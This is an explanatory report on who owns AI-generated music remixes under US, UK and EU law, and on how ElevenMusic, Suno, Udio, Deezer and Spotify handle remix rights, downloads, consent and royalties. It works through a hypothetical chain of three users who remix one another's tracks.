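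### How the United Kingdom and the European Union differ

In the United Kingdom, Ben might own part of his remix. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers music and other works that a computer generates without a human author. The author is taken to be whoever made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that, with a general-purpose AI, this will usually be the person who entered the prompt. Ben could claim the new bass line and drum part, but still not Ana's tune.

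However, the rule seems to contradict itself. It applies only to original works, and under later case law a work is original if it expresses its author's own creative choices and personal touch. A work without a human author seems unable to do that. The government thinks a court would find some way to give the rule effect, since Parliament must have intended it to have one, but no case has settled how.

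The government proposed in March 2026 to remove this protection, but the proposal does not itself change the law. Most people who answered the consultation questions on it agreed with removal, including 78 percent of those who used the online survey, though many of the responses came from the creative industries. Few AI companies defended the protection, and OpenAI said removal would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in its models' output. The government also found little evidence that anyone relied on the protection.

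Even after repeal, British remixers would still have a protection that American remixers lack, because the United Kingdom protects sound recordings regardless of human creativity. A recording of birdsong qualifies, and so does one generated by AI. The copyright belongs to the producer, the person who arranged for the recording to be made. That could be Ben, although ElevenLabs might argue that it made the important arrangements by building and running the system. Any part that merely copies an earlier recording gets no new copyright, so the technical method matters here too.

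The European Union has no equivalent of section 9(3). Its highest court asks whether a work is the author's own intellectual creation, reflecting free and creative choices. In a 2011 case about a portrait photograph, the court said a photographer can make such choices through the pose, lighting and framing. Choosing a genre such as "drum and bass" would probably not be enough. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's survey of other countries, EU member states agreed in 2024 that AI-generated content may qualify for copyright only if the human input was significant.

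The EU also requires its members to protect sound recordings, but its test for copying depends more on whether listeners can recognise the sample than the American test does. In *Pelham* (2019), a case about a two-second sample of the band Kraftwerk, the EU's Court of Justice held that the original recording's producer can object to even a very short sample, unless the new track makes it unrecognisable to the ear. A remix that made a singer's recorded vocal unrecognisable might therefore be lawful in the EU even if an American court found that it reused the actual sounds.

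The table shows the likely position before any contract changes it.

| Part of the remix chain | United States | United Kingdom, with section 9(3) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's words and tune | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Music the model added for Ben | Nobody | Possibly Ben | Probably nobody |
| Sound recording of Ben's AI remix | Probably nobody | Ben or ElevenLabs | Possibly Ben or ElevenLabs |
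| Chloe's verse | Chloe | Chloe | Chloe |

A track released worldwide could therefore contain a recording that Ben owns in London and that anyone may copy in New York.

### What a contract can change

A clause saying that users keep all rights in their songs settles ownership between the users and ElevenLabs, which cannot later claim Ana's lyrics or Ben's remix as its own. ElevenMusic has offered rights to users on every plan since September 2026, but Ben had no American copyright to keep, so the clause does not give him one. Similarly, if Ben signed a contract transferring "all rights" in the remix to a record label, the label would get only what he owned, which might be nothing.

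Contracts can still govern how tracks are used and who is paid or credited for them. By accepting the terms, Ana can give Ben the permission he needs without ever speaking to him. ElevenLabs could agree to pay Ben for streams even though he owns no copyright, or require Chloe to credit him. It can also restrict what users do with tracks and close the accounts of people who break the rules, whether or not copyright law would have stopped them.

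Most of these terms bind only the people who agreed to them. Suppose Ana's former bandmate uploaded her song without asking. The bandmate could not license what belonged to Ana by accepting the terms, so Ben and Chloe would have no valid permission from her, even if they had relied on the app in good faith. As with Marketplace songs, the terms also would not bind a stranger who copied Ben's drums from a video.

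A website's ban on copying may be unenforceable even against people who accepted its terms. The lyrics site Genius, which did not own the songs it transcribed, sued Google for breaching its terms of service by copying the transcriptions. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2022 that copyright law overrode the claim, because Genius was trying to enforce by contract what was essentially a copyright. Other American courts have been more willing to enforce such terms. If ElevenLabs tried to stop a user from copying an AI track that nobody owned, the result might depend on where it sued and what the user had promised. A promise to pay or give credit is easier to enforce than a promise only not to copy.

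The lawyers in Bloomberg Government advise artists to put their ownership shares in writing, because AI blurs the roles that music contracts usually assume. Chloe and Ana could do this with a short agreement on who may release the remix and how to split the income. They could include Ben if they thought he deserved a share.

### Whether remixers should get more protection

Supporters of stronger protection argue it would encourage people to make and publish more work. Ben may have found an audience that Ana never reached, yet in the United States he cannot stop a competitor from copying his drum and bass backing. Several companies told the U.S. Copyright Office that uncertainty about ownership makes AI-assisted work harder to license and sell. Others pointed to people with disabilities, for whom AI may be the only practical way to make music. Some worried that creators and AI companies would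 do better in countries with more generous laws.

Remixers also have an argument from fairness. Copyright protects a casual holiday snapshot that took a second to make, and in 1884 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that photographs have no author because a machine produces them. If pressing a button can be enough for a photographer, a remixer who spends an evening refining a prompt might reasonably ask for the same treatment. The Office answers that photographers choose the angle, location and exposure themselves, whereas a prompter leaves most such choices to the system. This is persuasive for Ben's single line, but less so for someone who edits a track section by section.

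The Office left open the possibility of a different conclusion if AI tools gave users more control, and editors like Composer do give them more. But the Office also warned that systems that rewrite or expand a user's prompt could weaken the user's claim. A co-writer like Muse may make many of the decisions that would otherwise have shown the user's authorship.

Opponents doubt that anyone needs copyright as an incentive to remix. A remix takes minutes and costs almost nothing, and people already make many without any assurance of copyright. The Office feared that a flood of protected AI output could make it harder for human authors to earn a living. Universal had told it that about 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute musicians' royalties.

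Another reason for caution is that copyright in remixes made with a one-line prompt could easily discourage the remixing it is meant to encourage. Chloe would need permission from Ben as well as Ana. After ten such remixes, the next user would need permission from 11 people, ten of whom had typed a few words. Ben could also threaten to sue anyone else who asked the same model for a drum and bass version of Ana's ballad and got something similar. They would have a defence if they had not copied his track, but they might have to prove it.

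Some respondents to the British consultation suggested, as a compromise, a right that would last two to ten years and protect AI output much like a sound recording. This would stop direct copying of Ben's track without giving him control over the idea of a drum and bass version. It would still protect millions of tracks that took almost no work, and services would have to monitor which rights had expired.

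The case for giving Ben a new right is weak as long as Ana's song has a human author. Ana can act against anyone who copies his whole remix, because the copy also contains her words and tune, and a contract could give Ben part of the income. He would have the least protection if Ana's song were entirely AI-generated, because then neither of them could stop the copying, but neither would have written any of the music either.

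## September 2026: users get rights to their songs, but remixes stay on the platform

On September 11, 2026, ElevenLabs gave every ElevenMusic user rights to the songs they make in the app and let them download lossless copies. But users cannot download a track that references another artist's song, so a remix of someone else's music stays in the app, where people can play it and remix it again.

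ElevenLabs released these changes with Music v2.5, a new version of its model. Mulliner said the new version produces more layered songs with more natural-sounding instruments. He described the company's agreement with Universal Music Group, announced a day earlier, as "separate from Music v2.5", but the timing may lead some users to suspect that Universal asked for the download block.

### What users can do with original songs

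A lossless file keeps all of the audio data, whereas an MP3 discards some to save space. Free users can download five lossless tracks a day and Pro subscribers 400 a month. These limits match the number of tracks each plan lets people generate, so someone who makes only original songs should be able to keep a copy of all of them. The earlier Pro limit, as listed by The AI Musicpreneur, was 10 high-quality downloads a month, or one for every 40 tracks a subscriber could make.

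ElevenLabs had promoted the app partly as a way to avoid exporting music. In the newsletter edition that ElevenMusic sponsored, The AI Musicpreneur praised the app for letting people publish and earn with "no distributor, no middleman". By November, White was telling users they could also download their tracks and "take them elsewhere". The app can save a finished track directly to SoundCloud, a streaming service where musicians upload their own work.

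Mulliner promised that users would keep their rights if they cancelled or downgraded, but added that "rights and commercial use vary by subscription tier". So Ana, who wrote the words and melody of the soul ballad, could have a lossless copy on the free plan and still lack ElevenLabs' permission to release it on Spotify. This limit would affect the recording the model generated. She owns her words and melody on any plan, so she could have a band record them and release that version instead.

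### Which terms apply to the app

Mulliner refers users to ElevenMusic's terms of use for the details of each plan. Those terms may overlap with ElevenLabs' general Music Terms, which the company updated on October 9. The Music Terms apply to ElevenLabs' music generator even "as a component of another ElevenLabs Service", which could include the app.

However, the usage limits in the Music Terms cannot apply to the ElevenMusic app, because they belong to the general ElevenLabs plans and ElevenLabs says the app requires a separate account and subscription.

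| | ElevenMusic app | General ElevenLabs plan |
|---|---|---|
| Music on the free plan | 5 tracks a day | 11 minutes a month |
| Downloads on the free plan | 5 a day, lossless | None |
| Music on Pro | 400 tracks a month | 304 minutes a month |
| Downloads on Pro | 400 a month, lossless | 500 minutes a month, lossless available |

A free user of the app who made five three-minute songs in one day would have 15 minutes of music, more than the general free plan allows in a month. Both services have a plan called Pro, so customers can easily look up the wrong rules. The general Pro plan permits release on streaming services, but someone who pays for ElevenMusic Pro can't rely on that permission.

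Most likely, ElevenMusic's terms determine what people may do with songs they make in the app, and the Music Terms, if they apply at all, add general rules of conduct. The Music Terms have no clause on which document prevails in a conflict. A court would probably give more weight to terms that ElevenLabs wrote specifically for the app.

### What the general terms would mean for remixers

Some clauses of the Music Terms fit poorly with a remixing app, which suggests that ElevenLabs wrote them mainly for its other products. Customers may not put any artist's name or song title in a prompt. Everyone who publishes on ElevenMusic is an artist, so when Ben turned Ana's ballad into drum and bass, he was not allowed to type her artist name or the ballad's title. The same clause prohibits prompts that include a distinctive part of a song's lyrics if a reasonable person would see it as a reference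 to that song. Read literally, this could stop Chloe, who remixed Ben's version and added a verse, from pasting Ana's chorus into her prompt next to her new words.

Customers keep any rights they have in their input and output "as between you and ElevenLabs", so this clause doesn't determine what rights Ana, Ben and Chloe have against each other. Customers also guarantee that they have all the rights needed to submit their input, and that using the output will not violate anyone else's rights.

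Ana can easily give this guarantee because she uploaded a recording of her own tune. Ben's position is harder because he only selected a song that was already in the app. Under the Music Terms, any recording a customer provides to the model counts as that customer's input, but Ben could argue that ElevenLabs provided this one. If he is wrong, he has guaranteed his right to use a song he knows almost nothing about. If Ana had copied her chorus from a stranger, Ben could unknowingly break his guarantee by using the remix.

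The ban on music libraries covers any collection of output that a customer offers for other people to use, download or build into their own content, even for free. Ana could not put ten AI-generated loops on her website for other producers to sample. Her ElevenMusic artist page might also meet the definition, because visitors can remix the tracks on it, but ElevenLabs would have little reason to object because it provides the remix feature. An ordinary release on a streaming service is exempt if the customer's plan permits one.

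The Music Terms require customers on the general free plan to credit the company when they distribute a song, with wording such as "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs". They do not require a remixer to credit the person who made the source track. They prohibit imitating a recording artist's voice only if the imitation could mislead people, so if Ana had sung the ballad, a clearly labelled remix imitating her voice might be allowed. ElevenMusic's own terms could be stricter on both points.

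### Which tracks users cannot download

Mulliner explained the download rule in one sentence, under the heading "Protecting the original creator", and didn't define what it means to "reference" another artist's song. A remix of a stranger's song clearly counts. Ana should still be able to download a waltz version of her own ballad, because it references no other artist's song.

The rule seems broader than copyright. If Ben's remix kept only the ballad's mood, he would not need Ana's permission under copyright law, but the app might still block the download because he started from her song. The rule also seems to cover songs that have no copyright. If Ana had typed one sentence and let the model write the whole ballad, other people could legally copy it, but Ben still could not download his remix.

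The rule is less clear further along a remix chain. Suppose Ana likes Chloe's verse and turns Chloe's version back into a soul ballad. Ana probably couldn't download the new track from the app because it starts from Chloe's track, even though it contains Ana's own words and tune. Mulliner mentioned no exception for the original creator, and no way for Ana to approve a download by Ben or Chloe.

The table applies the announced rules to the three tracks. To earn money from a track, its creator would also have to meet the payment conditions that AI Musicpreneur reported.

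| | Ana's ballad | Ben's remix | Chloe's remix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream in the app | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish in the app | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earn from streams in the app | If Ana qualifies | If Ben qualifies | If Chloe qualifies |
| Download | Yes | No | No |
| Release elsewhere | Depends on Ana's plan | No download, and Ben needs Ana's permission | No download, and Chloe needs Ana's permission |

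White did not mention the block when comparing ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative, so a new user could reasonably assume they can take any remix elsewhere. White also did not say whether people can save remixes to SoundCloud. If they can, a remix could leave the app without anyone downloading it.

### How Suno would treat the same songs

Suno uses "remix" for several tools, including ones that extend a song, change its speed or make a new version, which Suno calls a cover. Suno links every version back to the original and shows creators a list of all the remixes of their song, so Ana could find Chloe's version even though Chloe had started from Ben's.

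Suno is stricter than ElevenMusic about money. According to Suno's *Can I monetize a Remix?*, only the original creator can earn from a remix, and only if they subscribed both when they made the song and when they remixed it. Ben and Chloe could not earn from their remixes on any plan. Suno explains that remixers may not know whether a person or a model wrote the lyrics, so they should not try to make money from something they don't own.

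If Ana had made her ballad on Suno's free plan, she could not earn money even from her own remix of it. Suno makes an exception for songs that began as an upload containing the creator's own lyrics, melody and structure, and recommends making a new cover from the uploaded audio. Ana would not qualify, because her piano recording had the melody but no lyrics. ElevenLabs is more generous to people who start on a free plan. Under its Music Terms, a customer who upgrades gets the new plan's rights for every song already in the account.

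Suno is less consistent about who owns a remix. In its FAQ, Suno advises users to think about commercial use instead of ownership, but its help page *How do I make a Remix?* says that the rights to a remix "belong to the original creator". Taken literally, that would give Ana the rights to the verse Chloe wrote. Suno probably meant only that remixers cannot sell their versions, since a sentence on a help page is unlikely to transfer a copyright.

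Ben would be better off on ElevenMusic, where he can earn from streams in the app. Ana might prefer Suno because she could turn remixing off, see every version and know that nobody else was allowed to profit from her song. But Suno would have to enforce its ban on commercial use if Ben ignored it, whereas ElevenMusic makes it harder for him to release his remix by not giving him the file.

### Whether the block protects the original creator

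Without the block, Ben could download the remix, release it through a distributor, and collect royalties from services where neither Ana nor ElevenLabs could see his earnings. Ana would have to find the remix herself and complain to each service. The distributor might also register Ben's version with an automatic matching system such as YouTube's, which could then flag Ana's own video of the ballad. Most hobbyists could not afford a lawyer to sort this out, so the block could save them a lot of trouble.

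A determined user can get around the block by recording the remix as it plays, so the block mostly stops casual copying. It doesn't help a creator who dislikes having strangers change her song, or who wants a share of the money a remix earns in the app. ElevenLabs benefits from the block, since anyone who wants to hear a popular remix has to open ElevenMusic.

The rule also makes remixing less useful. ElevenLabs promoted the app at its relaunch as a way into DJing, but DJs normally need a file to load into mixing software or to play in a club without reliable internet. Ben cannot use his remix this way, even if Ana would be happy for him to. He also cannot edit it in professional music software or keep a backup.

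Ana could still use Ben's idea by asking for a drum and bass version of her own ballad and downloading that. It would not be identical to Ben's, but he probably could not stop her. This seems fair, since Ana wrote the song and Ben typed one line. Chloe loses more, because she wrote a verse and owns it but cannot download the track in which the model performs it.

ElevenLabs could protect Ana better by letting her decide whether Ben can download his remix. When he asked to download it, the app could send her a request with where he wanted to release it and what share of the income he offered. ElevenLabs must already be able to identify tracks that reference other people's songs, since it blocks downloads of them. For Chloe's version, it could ask Ana for permission and only notify Ben. This system would be slower than a blanket ban and would fail if Ana had uploaded someone else's song, but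 the current rule prevents releases that everyone involved would want.

### What happens if the service or the source track disappears

Users' access to their AI songs can change quickly. In October 2025, Udio, one of ElevenMusic's rivals, settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal and stopped letting subscribers download their songs, so they could no longer upload them to streaming services or use them in personal content. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) quoted a Reddit user who called the removal of the download button "absolutely unbelievable".

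ElevenMusic's restriction is much narrower, and the same announcement made original songs easier to download. But a remixer on ElevenMusic is in much the same position as those Udio subscribers. If ElevenLabs closed Ben's account or shut down the app, he could lose his remix and its audience.

Under the general Music Terms, changes that materially reduce customers' rights take effect 30 days after ElevenLabs notifies them, but changes that it considers necessary for legal or security reasons take effect immediately. If the app had the same rule, a Pro subscriber could use the 30 days to download up to 400 original songs, but could not save any remixes of other people's songs.

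Ben also depends on Ana. If she deletes the ballad, ElevenMusic could remove every remix of it, leave them all in place, or keep them playable but prevent new ones. Mulliner's announcement did not cover this. Unlike Ben, buyers on the Music Marketplace have paid for a licence and, according to ElevenLabs' *What am I purchasing on Music Marketplace?*, can download the file while they subscribe, so they are safer if a seller deletes a song.

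Removing all the remixes would respect Ana's wish to withdraw her song, but it would also take down Chloe's verse and end any income from her version. If the remixes stayed up, Ana could never fully withdraw a song once a stranger had remixed it. ElevenLabs could let Ana choose which remixes to remove, and warn their creators first. In the meantime, Chloe can protect her contribution by saving her lyrics and recording herself singing the tune on her phone before she publishes.

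## Since June 2026: fan remixes of commercially released songs

People who remix songs on ElevenMusic mostly start from another user's song, which few people have heard. Since June 2026, several music companies have released or announced tools for remixing well-known records. Deezer launched one in June, Spotify has been signing licences for another, and ElevenLabs agreed in September to build a third with Universal Music Group.

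### Deezer's Remix Lab

Deezer released Remix Lab in France on June 24. Listeners can change a song's tempo, add reverb or shift it into another genre. Constantin reported that Deezer deliberately built the feature without AI. According to Digital Trends, fans find the songs through contests in Deezer Club or on certain artists' pages, and Deezer might open the feature in other countries in the following months.

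Deezer offers a song for remixing only if its artist and rights holders have explicitly agreed. Other listeners can stream the remix, add it to playlists and share it inside Deezer. The royalties go to the original song's rights holders, so the remixer apparently earns nothing.

Deezer's pitch resembles the one for ElevenMusic. ElevenLabs promised to turn passive listeners into participants, while Deezer argued, in a statement that iMusician quoted, that young fans "are no longer passive listeners". It said they already alter songs on social media, but there is no way to pay the artists.

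### Spotify's planned covers and remixes

Spotify and Universal had announced a more ambitious tool on May 21. Subscribers could use its generative AI to turn a folk song into a dance track or hear it as if a different artist were singing. Only Premium subscribers who pay an extra fee will be able to make these versions, but every Spotify user will be able to play them, according to Music Business Worldwide. In the Citizen's *Spotify, Universal strike deal for fan AI remixes*, Charlie Hellman, Spotify's head of music, said the original artist and the songwriter would both share in the value.

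Merlin signed a licence for Spotify's tool on August 4, Kobalt on August 13, and Believe and its distribution service TuneCore on October 20. Merlin and Kobalt already had agreements with ElevenLabs, but those were for training a model, whereas Spotify's licences let subscribers change individual songs.

These companies have signed, but their artists can still choose whether to take part. Spotify described participation as optional for artists on the labels that Merlin represents. According to Hypebot, artists at Believe and TuneCore first choose whether to hear about AI programmes at all, and those who do then decide separately about Spotify's tool. Suppose Ana recorded her soul ballad with a band, released it through TuneCore and agreed both times. Ben could then pay to use Spotify's tool to turn it into drum and bass, and Ana would receive the royalties.

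Spotify may launch its AI covers and remixes tool in the first quarter of 2027 and charge $4 to $5 a month on top of a normal subscription. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) took these details from a Financial Times report of October 30, whose sources said neither the date nor the price was final. If 1 percent of Spotify's about 300 million subscribers bought the add-on, it would bring in $12 million to $15 million a month.

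According to the same report, Spotify plans to link each remix to the original song and count every play of the remix towards the original on its charts. If a remix of Ana's ballad got 200,000 plays, they would count towards the ballad's chart position even if none of those listeners opened the ballad itself. Listeners will also be able to put remixes in playlists.

Two of the three major record companies, Sony and Warner, were still negotiating in October. Spotify's co-chief executive Gustav Söderström had told investors in August that the company could launch without all of them and would first release a research preview to some users.

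### Universal's agreement with ElevenLabs

On September 10, Universal and ElevenLabs announced a multi-year agreement, ElevenLabs' first with a major record company. Fans will be able to make remixes and mashups on a new platform, and ElevenLabs promised "new track interpretations" and "personalized vocal experiences". The companies did not define these terms. A personalized vocal could mean a singer's AI voice addressing a fan by name, or the fan's own voice singing the lead. The companies also plan to develop audio products for artists and songwriters.

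Artists and songwriters must opt in, so fans will not be able to remix Universal's whole catalogue. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* noted that the companies had named no participating artists and disclosed no financial terms. The platform had no name or launch date. It was also unclear who would own a fan's remix and whether the fan could upload it to a streaming service.

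ElevenLabs will offer the platform separately from ElevenMusic, so the agreement gives ElevenMusic's users no right to remix Universal's songs. ElevenLabs's announcement makes the two products sound more different than they are, because it describes ElevenMusic as an app for "generating and editing original songs" and doesn't mention that users can remix each other's tracks.

The vocal feature is the most sensitive part of the agreement. The Next Web recalled that Universal spent 2023 getting an AI fake of two of its artists removed from streaming services, and is now licensing vocal work to a company known for cloning voices. The publication explained that a label would prefer synthetic vocals made with the artist's consent and a payment. It also noted that Universal's licence covers copyright but not ElevenLabs' duties under the European Union's AI Act, which requires transparency about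 synthetic voices.

On August 19 Universal also announced a remix licensing agreement with Hook, an app for remixing short clips to share on social media. According to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Partners with AI-Powered Remix App Hook* (2026), rights holders can set permissions for individual songs and individual features. Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, saw such licences as a way to turn AI companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers, and as a bet that playing with AI will make it less mysterious to fans.

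Suno made similar plans in the same week. The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026) reported that the plans might give major artists a new reason to take part. Shulman's *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* (2026) announced that artists at the two companies could choose to collaborate with fans through Suno for payment. Believe and TuneCore will also be able to distribute songs from Suno's new licensed model. That removes much of the advantage ElevenLabs gained in April, when Believe refused to distribute music from unlicensed generators.

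### Udio's Starstruck

Universal's first licence for an AI music generator went to Udio in October 2025, as part of the settlement after which Udio's subscribers lost their downloads. Universal Music Group announced that Udio would confine users' creations to a "walled garden" until a licensed service replaced the old one. Udio demonstrated the new service, a mobile app called Starstruck, to Kobalt's members in April 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*, drawing on an account by the research firm Water & Music, described four modes:

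- Cover produces a version of a song in the style of a different artist.
- Remix changes the genre or style of an existing recording.
- Reimagine keeps the lyrics and replaces the music.
- Create lets fans write lyrics for a chosen artist's voice, within limits on topic, language and style.

Users always have to pick a specific artist and song. The participating artist's rights holder will own the resulting recording, and the fan pays a subscription to make it and listen to it. ElevenLabs, by contrast, promises ElevenMusic's users that they own their recordings. A fan who typed only one line would usually have no American copyright to give up. A fan who writes lyrics in Create mode may have more to lose, because the fan is the author of those lyrics. The reported rule covers the recording but doesn't settle who owns the lyrics.

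Fans will not be able to export anything they make. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, told Kobalt's members that the app would encrypt its streams and put an inaudible watermark in every track. It would also create audio fingerprints, which other services could use to recognise and block uploads. These will work only if distributors and streaming services check for them. In July, Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reported that Udio had adopted copy protection for its streams.

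### How these services compare with ElevenMusic

The table gives the rules as the companies or the press have described them. Only ElevenMusic and Remix Lab were open to the public when these descriptions appeared.

| Service | What people can remix | Who consents | Who is paid | Can the remix leave? | How the original is credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenMusic | Tracks that users publish in the app | The creator, apparently by publishing | Remixers who qualify; the source creator's share is unclear | No download | ElevenLabs promises attribution but has not described it |
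| Deezer's Remix Lab | Selected commercial songs | Artists and rights holders | The original's rights holders | Sharing inside Deezer | Link to the original |
| Spotify's planned tool | Songs by participating artists and songwriters | Rights holders, then each artist | The original artist and songwriter | Not announced | Link, and chart credit for each play |
| Universal and ElevenLabs' planned platform | Songs by participating Universal artists | Artists and songwriters | Artists and songwriters, on undisclosed terms | Not announced | Not announced |
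| Udio's Starstruck, planned with Universal and others | Songs by participating artists | Artists and songwriters | Rights holders, including songwriters | No | The user selects a named artist and song |

ElevenMusic is the only one of these services that has offered remixers a share of the money. This suits an app whose users supply the catalogue, because ElevenLabs needs Ben to keep publishing as much as it needs Ana. Famous songs already have an audience, so Spotify can charge remixers instead of paying them. But Deezer and Spotify say clearly that the original artist earns money from a remix, while ElevenLabs has been much vaguer about Ana's earnings. A professional singer who uploaded her own recording to ElevenMusic could be worse off than one who took part in Remix Lab.

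The services for commercial songs also treat consent to remixing as a separate decision. On ElevenMusic, a creator seems to consent by publishing. Asking every hobbyist to approve every use would slow the app down, but Hook offers finer control through its permissions, even with a catalogue of more than three million recordings.

ElevenMusic's download block resembles Udio's walled garden, except that ElevenMusic's users can take their original songs elsewhere. Sanchez defended Udio's approach by arguing that "a highly controlled ecosystem is necessary" to make most artists and rights holders comfortable. That argument is strong when a label is deciding whether to license a valuable record, but weaker for ElevenMusic, where many source tracks have no label and some have no copyright. ElevenLabs may have preferred one rule that is easy to enforce.

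The planned services include better ways of giving credit. If ElevenMusic counted plays of Ben's remix towards the ballad's position in its own charts, Ana would gain some visibility even if nobody clicked on her name. ElevenLabs could do this whether or not it shared the money.

### Losing the version the artist chose

Some critics object to altering finished songs at all. Kołodziej (2026), in *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, calls a song "a pile of decisions". A singer, for example, may have kept a take in which the voice cracked because the perfect take meant nothing. Kołodziej objects that the artist considered other versions and released this one, and Spotify now wants to sell listeners a way to change it. Gizmodo expressed similar regret in *The Record Labels Are Done Fighting AI. Now They Want a Cut* that artists' work would become "modifiable material".

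Labels and publishers answer that fans have always done this. When Kobalt joined Spotify's tool, Spotify quoted Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, as saying that fans had long sought to engage more deeply with songs, including by making their own covers and remixes. Kołodziej agrees that people have always made covers, but thinks a good one needs a person with a reason to make it. When Johnny Cash sang "Hurt", he put something of himself into someone else's song and risked embarrassment, whereas a person writing a prompt doesn't have to do either.

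Kołodziej is persuasive about what makes a cover worth hearing, but many fans will not be trying to make art. Someone who speeds up a ballad for a run has not damaged the record. Publishing the remix is more serious, because other people may hear it before the original and take it for the artist's own work.

Artists who dislike the idea can decline. Olivia Rodrigo, who is signed to Universal, called using AI in her own music a "hard line", although she was not discussing Spotify's tool. A yes-or-no choice is less useful to an artist who would welcome a dance version but not a political one. The Urban Influencer's *Spotify’s AI Remixes Are Coming. Indie Artists Can’t Afford to Ignore Them* warned that fans could put offensive lyrics over an artist's music. Udio's limits on lyrics and Hook's permissions for each feature would reduce that risk.

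### Pressure to opt in

Artists may also feel financial pressure to allow remixes. Creative Bloq's *The Spotify AI remixing controversy is about more than just music* argued that if remixable songs attract more activity and appear in more playlists, other songs could become harder to find, and opting in "could quickly turn into an economic necessity".

Söderström said Spotify did not expect every artist to join. Artists can refuse even if their label has signed, but they still face commercial pressure to take part. Spotify's plan for the charts could increase that pressure, because plays of a song's remixes would count toward the song's total. A star could ignore this more easily than a new singer, and the Financial Times's sources said that today's biggest stars had been harder to sign than some veteran acts. Spotify could relieve some of the pressure by leaving remix plays out of its recommendations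 or by showing them separately in the charts.

Artists who are willing to allow remixes still need to know how their label contracts treat the income. Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* advises artists to ask when they will be paid, how they can audit the figures, and whether a service will tell them how often people use their songs. They should also ask about recoupment, in which a label keeps an artist's royalties until they cover its advance. An artist who still owed the label $50,000 might opt in and receive no cash from a hit remix.

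### Diluted royalties

Söderström told a conference in September that a fan's remix "actually increases the share of the streaming pool that you get". He presented this as new income for artists from the 1980s and 1990s, who until now had to hope that another musician would cover their songs. The argument is sound for artists who take part. If the people paid for the original song also receive all of a remix's royalties, remixes of that song cannot lower their earnings unless the value of a stream falls, because any play the original loses to a remix still pays them.

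But artists who don't opt in could lose money. Suppose Ana, who has not opted in, earns $1,000 from the earlier $100,000 pool because she has 500,000 of its 50 million streams. If remixes of other people's songs add 5 million streams, the total rises to 55 million and her payment falls to about $909, even though she has lost no listeners. The pool would have to grow to $110,000 to restore her $1,000. She would lose more if some of her listeners switched to the remixes. She would lose nothing if fans played the remixes only in place of the same artists' originals.

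Kołodziej expects remixing to favour catalogue songs "that were already winning", which would tend to move money from artists like Ana to better-known ones. Spotify describes the tool as a source of income on top of what artists already earn, and the add-on fees could enlarge the pool enough to protect Ana's income. Spotify could also pay for remix streams from the add-on fees alone, so that they didn't dilute the main pool. By October, it had not explained how it would divide the revenue.
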